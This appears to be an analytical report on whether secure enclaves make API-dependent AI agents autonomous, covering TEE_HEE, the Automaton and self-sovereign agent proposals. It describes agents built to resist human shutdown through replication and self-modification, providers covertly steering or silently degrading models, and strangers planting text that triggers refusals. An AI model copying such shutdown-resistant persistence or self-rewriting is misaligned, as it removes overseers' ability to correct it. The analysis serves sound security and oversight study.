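# Outside language-model APIs as a hidden controller of enclave-hosted agents

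## What does an enclave prove when the language model runs elsewhere?

An autonomous AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do next and acts on its output without a person approving each step. Some of these agents post on social media, trade assets or hold cryptocurrency, and anyone who deals with one has reason to ask whether the software or a person behind it is making the decisions. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and others in which developers allegedly manipulated an agent's output to advertise tokens.

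Running an agent inside secure hardware is meant to lock out both the operator (whoever deployed the agent) and the host (whoever runs the machine), and to let a stranger check remotely which program is running. But many agents do not contain a language model. They send text over a network API to a model run by another company, the provider. The secure hardware holds the wrapper, which is the agent's own program. It builds the prompts, calls the model, reads the replies and carries out the actions.

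### Enclaves, measurements and attestations

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. On an ordinary machine, the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a shared server, can see everything. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an enclave's isolation holds even against them.

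Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) extends enclave protection to whole virtual machines. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, TDX encrypts the virtual machine's memory, isolates its processor registers, and places a software module between it and the host. Some memory has to stay shared so that data can get in and out, and the hypervisor fully controls the content of that memory. Anything sensitive that leaves the enclave therefore needs its own encryption. Intel also states that protecting the virtual machine against denial of service by the host is not a security objective of TDX, so the host can still shut it down.

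A remote person cannot learn what code is running from isolation alone. The hardware therefore computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the loaded code and settings. The hash is short, and in practice nobody can find a second program with the same one. The hardware then issues an attestation, a signed statement that contains the measurement.

Remote attestation on TDX takes two steps. The TDX module first produces a local report, which only the same machine can check. A separate Intel enclave then verifies that report and turns it into what Intel calls a quote, which anyone can verify remotely against Intel's keys.

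The program inside may also put 64 bytes of its own choosing into the report, and a good deal depends on this small field. It is how a key made inside the enclave gets tied to the attestation:

1. The program generates a key pair inside the enclave. The private key never leaves.
2. It hashes the public key, puts the hash in the free field and requests an attestation.
3. The counterpart, meaning a person or another agent that relies on the attestation, checks that the signature leads back to Intel and that the measurement matches the published code.
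4. The counterpart hashes the public key it has received and compares the result with the field.

If everything matches, the counterpart can conclude that any message validly signed with that key came from that program. Without the link between the key and the attestation, an operator could show a genuine attestation from one machine and send messages from another. The counterpart can also send a fresh random number for the program to include in the attestation, which prevents anyone from passing off an old attestation as new.

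Even without an outside language model, attestation "proves code identity, not benignity", as Xie and colleagues put it. A matching measurement is useful only if somebody has read the source code and can rebuild it to the same hash. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues make a related distinction in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for attestation. They treat trust as a choice that one party makes about another system, and trustworthiness as a quality of that system that can inform the choice. An attestation supplies evidence of trustworthiness, but the counterpart still has to decide whether to trust the system.

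### The agent as a loop

Grigor and colleagues give a compact definition of an agent. It is a pair (Core, 𝒯), where Core is a language model and 𝒯 is the set of tools the agent may use: a web search, a wallet, a social media account. At each step the model receives the transcript h of everything so far and returns some text y together with a set T of tool calls:

(y, T) = Core(h)

In each pass of the loop, the wrapper runs the tools in T, appends their results to the transcript, and calls the model again. The wrapper controls what goes into h and how it acts on (y, T), but the agent's reasoning and choices come from Core.

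When the model sits behind an API, the wrapper sends h out and treats whatever comes back as Core(h), without computing Core itself. Grigor and colleagues assume that every outside component, including the model service, behaves according to its specification. Their threat model excludes faulty components and collusion between a component and the host, which is reasonable for their purpose of catching a dishonest host. They explain that enclaves suit agents that run a model locally. For an agent that calls an API, the provider would have to change its own serving systems, which they consider typically infeasible for large services.

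### TEE_HEE: three parts inside, one outside

TEE_HEE, which went live on X (formerly Twitter) on 29 October 2024, was an early and unusually well-documented attempt to prove that nobody was steering an agent. Its makers came from Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport, a project of the blockchain research group Flashbots. Their launch post, which Nous Research published, starts from existing agent accounts such as truth_terminal, whose operator had to copy the model's output and post it by hand. Followers of such an account cannot tell whether its operator is honest.

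The makers named four parts of an agent that a developer could control:

- the memory, a database from which the agent retrieves text;
- the agent loop;
- the accounts the agent uses;
- the foundation model, meaning the large language model that produces the replies.

Nous Research and Teleport put the agent's memory, loop and accounts inside a TDX enclave. For the model, they disclosed that they were "explicitly relying on trusting OpenRouter", a router that forwards an agent's calls to one of several model providers. The project's README, *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), lists the same dependence under current limitations.

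The developers did secure the agent's accounts and Ethereum key, which took considerable work. The program in the enclave prompted them for the password of an email account, checked that the account had no recovery options, and replaced the password with one it generated. It then used a browser to log in to X, where it changed the password and linked email address and removed phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions. It then obtained an access token that let it read and post. It also generated an Ethereum private key that never left the enclave.

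Right after the password change, the program requested an attestation with the account's username in the free field. This is the key-binding trick with a username in place of a public key. An attestation containing the username could exist only once the program had taken over the account. Seven days after launch, the program printed the credentials to a debug log so that the developers could recover the account. The developers could also stop the machine at any time during that week.

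How would an outsider check all this? Phala's *TEE Meme Coin Community* walks through it; Phala supplied Dstack, the framework on which TEE_HEE ran. TDX has measurement registers that software can extend but not overwrite. A register R starts at zero, and each new item c changes it by the rule

R_new = SHA-384(R_old ‖ c)

where ‖ means joining the two strings and SHA-384 is a standard hash function. The final value depends on every item and on their order, so a verifier who has the list can replay it and compare the result with the attestation. In TEE_HEE's case the list for the application register had three entries: a hash of the base file system, a hash of a certificate, and a hash of the configuration file that names the program's image and lists its settings.

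That configuration file also held API keys, which had to stay secret. Phala worked around this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof showed that the file with the measured hash names the published program image. A verifier could therefore learn which program ran but not the hidden settings, and would have to work out from the source code how much those settings could change the program's behavior. Phala also conceded that the base image was not yet fully reproducible from source.

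Better engineering can close these gaps, which all concern the wrapper. The verifier knew only the name of the company behind the model.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used the same layout in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answering over an outside API. They wanted to let an operator prove that a guardrail, a filter for unsafe or false output, had processed a given response. The attested program takes a user's input x and produces a response r, and the attestation contains both the program's measurement and Hash(x, r). To test the system against attacks, they altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the response shown to the user in another 100. Verification detected the tampering every time.

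None of those attacks tampered with the text the model returned. In one of the two set-ups, the guardrail was itself a language model, Llama Guard 3, which the wrapper called through OpenRouter. In that set-up, proof that the guardrail ran showed only that the wrapper had asked an outside service for a verdict and applied the answer. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this. Their wrapper's public code lists the APIs it calls, and they write that "whether to trust the external APIs is a choice for the verifier".

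### One post, step by step

TEE_HEE posted every 30 minutes. The table follows one post from prompt to publication, assuming that the wrapper encrypts its connections and checks each server's certificate.

| Step | Who can read the text | Who can change it | Does the attestation cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrapper builds the prompt from its instructions and memory | Nobody outside the enclave | Nobody outside the enclave, though any outside posts it includes are their authors' words | Yes, the code that builds the prompt |
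| The encrypted prompt crosses the host's network | Nobody; the host sees size, timing and destination | Nobody undetected; the host can delay or drop it | The sending code only |
| The router decrypts the prompt and forwards it | The router | The router | No |
| The provider runs a model on the prompt | The provider | The provider, both prompt and reply | No |
| The reply returns through the router | The provider and the router | The provider and the router | No |
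| The encrypted reply crosses the host's network | Nobody; the host sees size and timing | Nobody undetected; the host can delay or drop it | The receiving code only |
| The wrapper reads the reply and sends the post | Nobody outside the enclave until it is sent | Nobody outside the enclave | Yes, the code that reads and acts |
| X publishes the post | Everyone | X, which can remove it | No |

The host can achieve little at any step, as the designers intended. TLS, the encryption that secure websites use, protects traffic on the network. The wrapper and the server agree on keys that only they hold, so the host carries encrypted bytes, and the receiver rejects any message the host alters. Jin and colleagues also suggest certificate pinning, where the wrapper accepts only a certificate fixed in advance, to help prove that it reached the genuine API.

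But TLS protects text only between the two ends of a connection, and here one end is the router. According to Xie and colleagues, the agent's encrypted session ends at the router, which opens a separate one to the provider. By design, the full prompt, the full reply and every tool input and output exist in plain text on the router's machines. The agent can't tell a reply that the router has rewritten from one it has passed along unchanged.

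The companies' own documents confirm this access. According to its current data policy, OpenRouter does not store prompts by default, but it screens requests in transit for child sexual abuse material and sorts a small sample of prompts into categories. Both require unencrypted text. OpenRouter also tells its customers that each provider it routes to has its own rules on logging and retention. OpenAI notes that its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts and responses. Every extra service on the route adds an operator with access to the prompts, a point that *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes about intermediaries in general.

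An agent could skip the router and call the provider directly, so the router would not see the prompt. Encrypting the connection out of the enclave also hides the prompt from the host. The provider can still read it, because an ordinary model server needs the prompt in plain text to answer it. Attested GPUs can change this if the provider uses them.

### A faithful run on somebody else's text

An enclave does not ensure an agent's autonomy if the model runs elsewhere, though enclaves are sometimes credited with this. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025), a study of token-issuing agents, says that an enclave shields an agent's logic and keys from outsiders, "ensuring genuine autonomy and resistance to human interference at the hardware layer". Resistance to interference is about right for the keys and the wrapper, but the formal definition of what an enclave guarantees shows why autonomy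 does not follow.

Xie and colleagues call the relevant property execution integrity. An attacker breaks it by getting someone to accept an output that differs from Run(in), the result of running the loaded program on the input "in". The definition does not restrict the input. Suppose the provider or router replaces the model's actual reply, y, with y′. The wrapper still outputs exactly what the published code produces from y′, and the measurement does not change, so an attestation cannot detect the substitution.

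Birkholz and colleagues say that a verifier must appraise every part of a composite device to judge whether the whole is trustworthy. An agent like TEE_HEE comes with evidence for the wrapper but none for the model. Signing each reply would help only partly. *AEX* (2026) proposes a scheme for signing API responses in which a valid signature ties a particular output to a particular request, but does not prove that the provider added no hidden prompt or that it used a specific set of model weights. Proof that a program ran unaltered does not show how its inputs were produced, and the model's reply is the most important input to an agent that calls an outside model.

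## Does whoever supplies the replies control the agent?

The wrapper cannot distinguish a model's real reply from a substitute, so the provider's power over the agent depends on what the wrapper does with the replies. The provider has almost no power if the model only chooses between two greetings, but it can control the whole machine if the wrapper runs any command the model writes.

A small extension of Grigor and colleagues' loop makes this exact, though the extension is not theirs. Keep h for the history, the transcript so far. Write r for the whole reply, text and tool calls together, and W for the attested wrapper. The agent's next action is then

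a = W(h, r)

The argument runs as follows:

1. Attestation fixes W, since any change to the wrapper's code would show in the measurement.
2. With W fixed, the action depends only on h and r. Clock readings, account balances and tool results all count as part of h.
3. The provider chooses r. It can return the model's honest output, some other text, or nothing at all.
4. So the provider can bring about any action that W would take on some reply, and cannot use its replies to bring about any other.

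Call that set of actions the provider's reach:

Reach(h) = { W(h, r) : r is any possible reply }

An honest provider returns the model's real output, which produces one member of the set, W(h, Core(h)). A dishonest provider, or a router that rewrites replies in transit, can produce any member. If W ignores the reply, the set has only one member and the provider controls nothing.

The provider's influence also grows over time, because the wrapper adds each reply to the history h. A false statement that the provider plants on Monday is still there on Thursday and can mislead an honest model, even if the agent has changed providers by then.

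The claim that attestation fixes W is weakest for agents that rewrite themselves. One example is the Automaton, an open-source agent that the developer Sigil Wen released in February 2026. According to its README, Conway Research's *Automaton*, the agent can run shell commands, install tools and edit its own source code while running. The README does not mention an enclave. If such an agent ran in one, a measurement taken at startup would describe only the first version of W, and a provider could write the next version through its replies.

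### A hundred coins

Suppose an agent holds 100 coins. Its wrapper lets it pay out at most 5 coins a day in total, and only to three recipients, A, B and C. The model proposes payments, and the wrapper blocks any that break these rules. The provider turns hostile on Monday morning and stays hostile for a week.

The provider can move 35 coins to A by Sunday night. It can also pay nobody, which may do more harm if B is the company that rents the agent its server. Counting only whole coins, it has 56 ways to divide each day's allowance. But it cannot pay a fourth recipient or bring the balance below 65.

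| What the provider tries within the week | With the daily cap | With the cap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay one listed recipient as much as possible | 35 coins over seven days | All 100 coins in one payment |
| Withhold every payment | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pay somebody off the list | Fails | Fails |
| Run the balance down | To 65 coins | To zero |

Without the cap, only the list of recipients still protects the agent. A provider with no ties to A, B or C can waste the agent's money but cannot take it for itself. But an agent that pays for its own model calls has to put its provider or router on the list. That company could then make the agent pay it 35 coins a week with the cap, or everything at once without it.

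Even with the cap, the money runs out after 20 days. The delay helps only if somebody is watching and can intervene, and an enclave built to lock the operator out may leave nobody able to intervene.

The spending cap works because the wrapper checks a number that the provider does not supply. Writing "never spend more than 5 coins a day" into the prompt would not reduce the provider's reach, because a hostile provider could run a model that ignores the prompt. Adding a second check by a model from the same provider would not help either, for the same reason.

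The Automaton has a written constitution of three ranked laws, beginning with "Never harm". Conway Research calls the file immutable and says the agent cannot modify it. But applying a rule against harm or deception takes judgment, and this agent gets that judgment from the language model's replies. A substituted reply could therefore lead the agent to break all three laws without any change to the file.

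It is harder to limit what an agent says than what it spends. TEE_HEE posted every 30 minutes, or 336 times a week. Unless a wrapper filters the text, the provider can make each post say almost anything X will publish.

### Would a provider bother?

A large provider serves many customers and has little reason to care about one agent's 100 coins. To target that agent, it would need a motive, a way to identify the agent's requests, and a way to treat them differently.

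Model suppliers may find it easy to identify these agents. The API key identifies an account, payments leave records, and prompts often contain the agent's name or wallet address. An Automaton generates an Ethereum wallet when it first starts, then uses it to sign in and obtain its API key. The same wallet is its public identity in a blockchain registry. Conway, which supplies the agents with models from several companies, could therefore match a public agent to an API account by looking up its wallet address. OpenAI or Anthropic might see only Conway's account and have to rely on the text of the prompts. An operator can hide some of these clues, but it is hard to hide text the model needs from whoever runs the model.

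At least one API company has publicly linked a purchase to an agent. The Innermost Loop's newsletter *Welcome to February 13, 2026* (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that set up a second bot and used its own crypto wallet to buy API credits for that bot. The company confirmed the sale as its first documented case of an agent buying credits autonomously. The company may have learned this from someone else after the sale, but it then knew which customer was the agent.

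The objection is still right that an indifferent provider is unlikely to attack a particular agent, and for small sums that may be all a counterpart needs to know. But a provider can change an agent's behavior without knowing the agent exists. When it retires a model or adjusts its filters for all customers, the replies the agent receives change too. A company outside the enclave has then decided how the agent will behave from then on, even though nobody set out to steer it.

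### A power that nobody uses

By the standard TEE_HEE's makers applied to themselves, a provider's power over the replies counts as control even if the provider never uses it. They gave up the password to the agent's X account because outsiders could not have checked a promise never to use it.

A model provider is less likely than an operator to tamper with an agent's output. An operator often stands to gain from faking it, and some have reportedly done so, while a provider caught rewriting replies would put its whole business at risk. But a counterpart who relies on this difference is judging a company's incentives, and attestation was supposed to make that kind of judgment unnecessary.

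How much this matters depends on the stakes. Someone who swaps 2 coins with the agent this afternoon needs only a provider that is unlikely to interfere in the next few minutes. If someone instead leaves the 100 coins in the agent's care, let p be the chance that the provider abuses its position in a given week. The expected loss that week is at most 35p coins with the cap and 100p coins without it. If p is one in a thousand, those limits are 0.035 and 0.1 coins, which are hardly worth worrying about.

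But p rises with the amount of money at stake, and it may jump if the agent does something the provider objects to or if a government orders the provider to act. A counterpart who wants the agent to publish criticism of its own provider, or to hold money during a dispute with that provider, can't rely on the low everyday value of p.

### Independent of whom?

TEE_HEE's makers claimed only that they themselves were not steering their agent, not that it was free of everyone's control. The reach argument does not refute this claim unless the makers could also influence the replies, for example by running the model service themselves or by changing settings on the API account.

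With W fixed, the two claims differ in who must be unable to change the agent's actions. An agent is independent of its operator if the operator cannot change them, and independent of everyone only if nobody can. Hardly any useful agent could meet the second condition. Strangers whose posts enter the agent's history can also influence it, but only through how the model responds to those posts, while the provider can write the model's reply directly.

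Conway Research describes the Automaton as a "sovereign AI agent" with "No human operator required". An agent that needs no operator may still have one who can interfere. The Automaton's creator writes its first prompt, can read its logs and has the right to audit every change it makes to itself. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, discussed whether "sovereign" fits an agent that rents its model.

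### Buterin and the Automaton

Wen announced the Automaton on X on 17 February 2026. CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* reports that he claimed to have made the first AI able to pay its own way, improve itself and copy itself without human involvement. Each agent pays for its servers and model calls in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies pegged to an ordinary currency, and stops when its balance reaches zero. A successful agent can start and fund a child agent with its own wallet. Nancy's *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course* (2026) reports that the project had more than 18,000 registered agents within days.

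Buterin replied on 19 February with a post that begins "Bro, this is wrong." ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reproduces the opening. He objected to lengthening the "feedback distance between humans and AIs", by which he seems to mean how far an AI runs before people can see the results and correct it. He wrote that a longer distance produces slop for now, rather than the useful work people need, and maximizes the risk of an irreversible outcome that harms humanity once AI becomes dangerous.

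Buterin also objected to the claim that the Automaton is sovereign, because it runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CryptoRank quotes him accusing Wen of perpetuating the idea that "centralized trust assumptions can be put in a corner and ignored". This is close to the reach argument. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* concludes that attaching a wallet to a centrally run model does not decentralize the model. Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) adds that a company can shut a model down, censor it, downgrade it or change its policies, though this list seems to be the article's elaboration and not Buterin's wording.

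Under the Automaton's rules, the wrapper switches an agent to a cheaper model when its balance runs low. Whoever sets the price of model calls can therefore also push an agent onto a weaker model, or stop it altogether, without changing any replies.

Buterin's two complaints need different fixes. If Wen put an open-weight model inside each agent's enclave, the agents would no longer depend on OpenAI or Anthropic. But the feedback distance would grow, because staff at those companies would no longer have a chance to notice a misbehaving agent and cut it off. Someone who wants humans close to the machine therefore has some reason to prefer a model accessed through an outside API.

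Buterin's own setup avoids both problems. LeoDex's *Vitalik Buterin Builds Self-Sovereign AI Setup, Calls for Ethereum-Specific Models* describes an open-weight model, Qwen3.5:35B, running on his laptop at up to 90 tokens (word fragments) per second. No provider supplies the replies, and the person using them is present. Sovereignty here belongs to the user. That fits a contrast he drew in January 2025 between self-replicating AI life, which he called "AI done wrong", and "mecha suits for the human mind".

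Wen came closest to answering Buterin's post in an interview he gave the same day, though he may not have had Buterin in mind. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he argues that building such agents in the open, where a community can watch how they develop, is safer than building them behind closed doors. That partly addresses the worry about feedback distance, but it does not address the dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic. Published code lets anyone work out what a provider could make the agent do, but not whether the provider is doing it.

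Wen also said in the interview that the bottleneck was autonomy rather than intelligence, because a person still has to log in or authorize a payment before an AI can do anything significant. An agent with a wallet no longer needs a person to make payments, but it still depends on the company whose language model supplies its replies.

Others defended the experiment. Nancy quotes Wei Dai, a research partner at the investment firm 1kx, who thought it was futile to tell people what not to build and preferred to shape the platforms on which "sovereign agents" run. Nader Dabit, formerly of the blockchain company Eigen Labs, said that crypto needs more experiments like this, even ones that fail. Both are reasons to let Wen try, but neither is evidence about whether his agents are sovereign.

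### What "self-sovereign" means to Qu and colleagues

Two months later came a more careful definition. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define such an agent as a persistent AI system that sustains itself by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts without ongoing human participation. It has four properties:

- operational independence, meaning that it works without real-time human oversight;
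- resource autonomy, meaning that it earns and spends enough to keep going without a fixed human sponsor;
- persistence, meaning that it can move or copy itself, so that no single actor can easily shut it down;
- adaptive capability, meaning that it can change its behavior, strategies or tools as conditions change.

They divide the route to self-sovereignty into four levels. This report adds the right-hand column below, which applies the reach argument to an agent that gets all its replies from one provider.

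| Level | What the agent can do | What a hostile provider could do through its replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Use tools on a sponsor's accounts and money | Misuse the tools until the sponsor revokes access |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold funds and earn enough to cover its costs | Misspend the funds, within the wrapper's limits |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies of itself on new machines | Misdirect every copy at once |
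| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own code | Rewrite the wrapper |

Dependence on a model provider is not one of the four properties, and no level tests for it. The provider appears mainly as a cost. An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue E[R] covers its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The terms on the right are the costs of model inference, outside tools and APIs, computing and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. The condition holds as long as the agent can pay for its replies, regardless of who writes them.

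At level 2, Qu and colleagues identify the host and any account that requires a verified identity as points of outside control, because losing access to either can disable an agent no matter how much money it has. They also warn that a developer who shares a wallet with the agent's copies can hinder them by withdrawing the funds. Yet they expect self-sovereign agents to buy inference from services that accept cryptocurrency, such as OpenRouter.

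Some of Qu and colleagues' wording could cover a provider. If every copy of an agent depends on one company for replies, that company can shut them all down, so the agent arguably lacks persistence. Level 3 requires the agent to start copies faster than others take them down (λ_spawn > λ_takedown), but faster copying doesn't help if closing one account stops every copy. At level 4, no "single administrative domain" should direct or control the agent. Read literally, that rules out an agent whose only provider can rewrite the replies it receives, but Qu and colleagues do not draw that conclusion.

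One proposed answer to centralized control is to spread execution across several providers and jurisdictions. An agent that can switch model providers can survive being cut off by one of them, but whichever provider answers at each step still chooses the reply. A wrapper could limit that power by sending each payment decision to three providers and paying only when at least two name the same recipient and amount. No single provider could then force a payment, though a router that handled all three calls still could. This method suits choices from a short list better than free text, because even untampered models will seldom produce the same sentence.

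The Automaton has a wallet and can copy and modify itself, as the higher levels require. But it runs on Conway's cloud, which in February 2026 still depended on its founder's credit. Wen told interviewers that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, the agents were using them up within minutes, and he had maxed out his personal credit cards trying to keep up.

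## How can a provider change, filter or cut off the replies?

When an agent's account runs out of credit, its model calls fail with an error that its wrapper can read. A provider can also change what an agent receives in less obvious ways, some of which leave nothing in the reply for the wrapper to detect.

Suppose the wrapper sends the history h. The provider can put extra text s in front of it, choose which model M runs, and pass the output through a filter F before sending it back:

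r = F(M(s + h))

The wrapper's code usually assumes that s is empty, M is the model it requested and F changes nothing. It has access only to h and r, so it can't check these assumptions directly. The provider can also refuse to answer.

### Instructions the caller never sees

Chat models usually read a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the conversation. The wrapper supplies this prompt, and the provider can add to it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* calls such additions "response steering". If a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts requests, detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt.

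Such a classifier could plausibly label an agent that posts to social media around the clock as a spammer. The agent's posts might then turn cautious or bland, and its followers would attribute the change to its character.

The wrapper has almost no chance of detecting text that the provider adds to the input, because the reply arrives in the usual format. It could compare its own input token count with the one the provider reports, but the provider can leave its additions out of that count.

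### A different model under the same name

The provider decides which weights (the model's learned parameters) to run for the model name in an API call. It could substitute a newer version, a smaller model or a compressed copy under the same name. Compression often means quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The compressed copy is cheaper to run and will often give similar replies, so a provider could have an ordinary commercial reason to use it.

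A wrapper can notice a substitution if the provider reports it. Replies from OpenAI and Anthropic include a field naming the model that answered. In February 2026, that field showed that OpenAI was sending some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the older GPT-5.2. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), classifiers monitor each session, and when they detect signs of suspicious cyber activity, OpenAI sends the whole request to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking.

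A user quoted in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Hacker News thread, noticed that Codex suddenly became slower and "got very different feeling". The user turned on logging and found that the response named gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. This is one person's log, but it fits OpenAI's own account. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the latest alpha version of its command-line client showed a message about rerouting, and that all clients will show it within days. The response therefore included the information before most clients displayed it. A wrapper that compared the model field with the name it had requested would have caught the switch immediately.

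At the time, OpenAI applied these checks to whole accounts, though it planned to judge individual requests in most cases. Affected customers could regain access to the model by joining a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. An agent that has locked out its operator may have nobody to apply for it.

The provider fills in the model field, so it can hide a model swap by leaving the old name in place. The wrapper would then need to run statistical tests on many replies to find even a sign of the swap.

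### The silent limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as its most capable generally available model. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said that classifiers would redirect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as suspected distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor), to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

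Anthropic set out a fourth restriction in the system card, a safety document of 319 pages. It covered requests aimed at frontier model development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic later replaced the passage, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, had copied it out. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, less effectively than it could, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". The passage named three methods:

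- prompt modification, which changes the text the model reads;
- steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its output in a chosen direction;
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behavior by training a small number of weights.

In the formula above, the first method changes s and the other two change M. The provider could still truthfully label the reply as Fable 5, since most of the model would be the same. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

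Crude versions of such a measure can be noticeable. According to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early prototypes caused the model to fail repeatedly in its reasoning, which looked like distress. The launched version did not increase apparent distress. A wrapper would have had little evidence of it except weaker answers on a few subjects, and would have needed to know how good those answers should have been to recognize them as weaker.

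Anthropic had different reasons for restricting these requests and for hiding the restriction. It worried about speeding up other developers whose systems might pose similar risks without similar safeguards. Its terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, but it wanted a barrier against the customers most willing to break those terms. After the protests, it also cited national security. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that foreign adversaries could otherwise use Claude to optimize their own chips. The article describes the original measure as a switch to a weaker model, but the passage Willison copied expressly ruled that out.

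*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement that gives the reasons for secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard for weak spots, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false alarms.

The policy quickly drew criticism from people who disagree about much else. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects several responses. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called Anthropic "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly helped those who say that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research, so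 the frontier would keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that medical researchers who use AI would suffer too.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended the restriction but called hiding it a serious mistake. For an agent, that is the most important objection, because its wrapper can respond to an open refusal by stopping or asking another model, but it will act on an answer that the provider has quietly weakened.

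On 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a refusal with a reason. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false alarms while the company refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Anthropic changed its policy within two days and could change it back as quickly, because nothing about an API call prevents the provider from using the hidden methods again.

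### A refusal that looks like a success

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents the interface that Fable 5 and several newer Claude models use. When a classifier declines a request, the API returns HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, with the `stop_reason` field set to "refusal". If the model had not started answering, the content is an empty list. Another field usually names the category: cyber, biology, frontier model development, extraction of the model's reasoning, or general harms.

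At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate for any one agent may be far from that average. An agent that posts recipes may never be refused, while one that looks for bugs in financial software may be refused constantly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some cyber requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

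Text from strangers can also set off a classifier. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the checks on Claude Opus 5, a later model, cover everything the model reads, including memory, files, search results and connected tools. Someone with no access to the enclave, the account or the provider could therefore post text that resembles malware where an agent is likely to read it. Once the wrapper adds that text to the history, every call may end in a refusal until the wrapper removes it.

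When a model refuses a request, API customers get an answer from another model only if they have asked for one. Anthropic lets the wrapper name up to three fallback models in advance or set the fallback to "default", which lets Anthropic choose one based on the category of refusal. The reply names the model that answered and marks the handoff. Later calls in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour.

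A counterpart who reads the published wrapper can see every candidate if the code lists them by name. If the code uses "default" instead, the counterpart learns only that Anthropic will choose, and Anthropic does not publish the default routes for each model.

The refusal category for extracting reasoning could cause problems for agents meant to prove their autonomy. Such an agent might publish its full reasoning so that followers can see how it reached a decision. But Anthropic may refuse a prompt that asks the model to write out its internal reasoning, even in a field of structured output. It offers summaries instead and recommends no fallback model for this category, so somebody has to rewrite the prompt. If the prompt is part of the measured code, rewriting it changes the measurement, and an operator who gave up the power to update the agent cannot rewrite it.

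### What a careless wrapper does

A wrapper that expects every successful response to contain an answer can go wrong in several ways:

| What the wrapper does | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|
| Watches only for HTTP errors | It records a success, and its monitoring shows no problem |
| Reads the first item of the content without checking that there is one | It crashes, and may meet the same refusal when it restarts |
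| Treats missing text as an empty answer | It publishes a blank post or skips the post |
| Treats a missing tool call as a decision to do nothing | It misses a payment that was due |
| Sends the same request again | It usually gets another refusal and may pay for each one |
| Sets up a fallback only for its main loop | Helper agents started by its tools still get bare refusals |

Suppose the agent with 100 coins has a server bill due to B. A classifier stops the request before the model processes it. The wrapper finds no payment among the tool calls and continues without paying, so B eventually switches off the server.

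Retrying a refused request can be expensive. Anthropic charges for a refusal in the biology, frontier development and reasoning categories even when the model produced no output. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, each such refusal costs $1 for an agent with a history of 100,000 tokens. Retrying once a minute would cost $1,440 a day, before any discount for cached text.

The damage is worse when the refused call was a safety check. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* suggests using a small model to screen incoming text for hidden instructions, and warns that a classifier can decline the screening request and leave no verdict. The wrapper should then treat the text as suspicious. If it blocks text only after a clear warning, it would let this text through. Attestation would not reveal this mistake, but a counterpart who reads the code could find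 it.

### Changes to proposed tool calls

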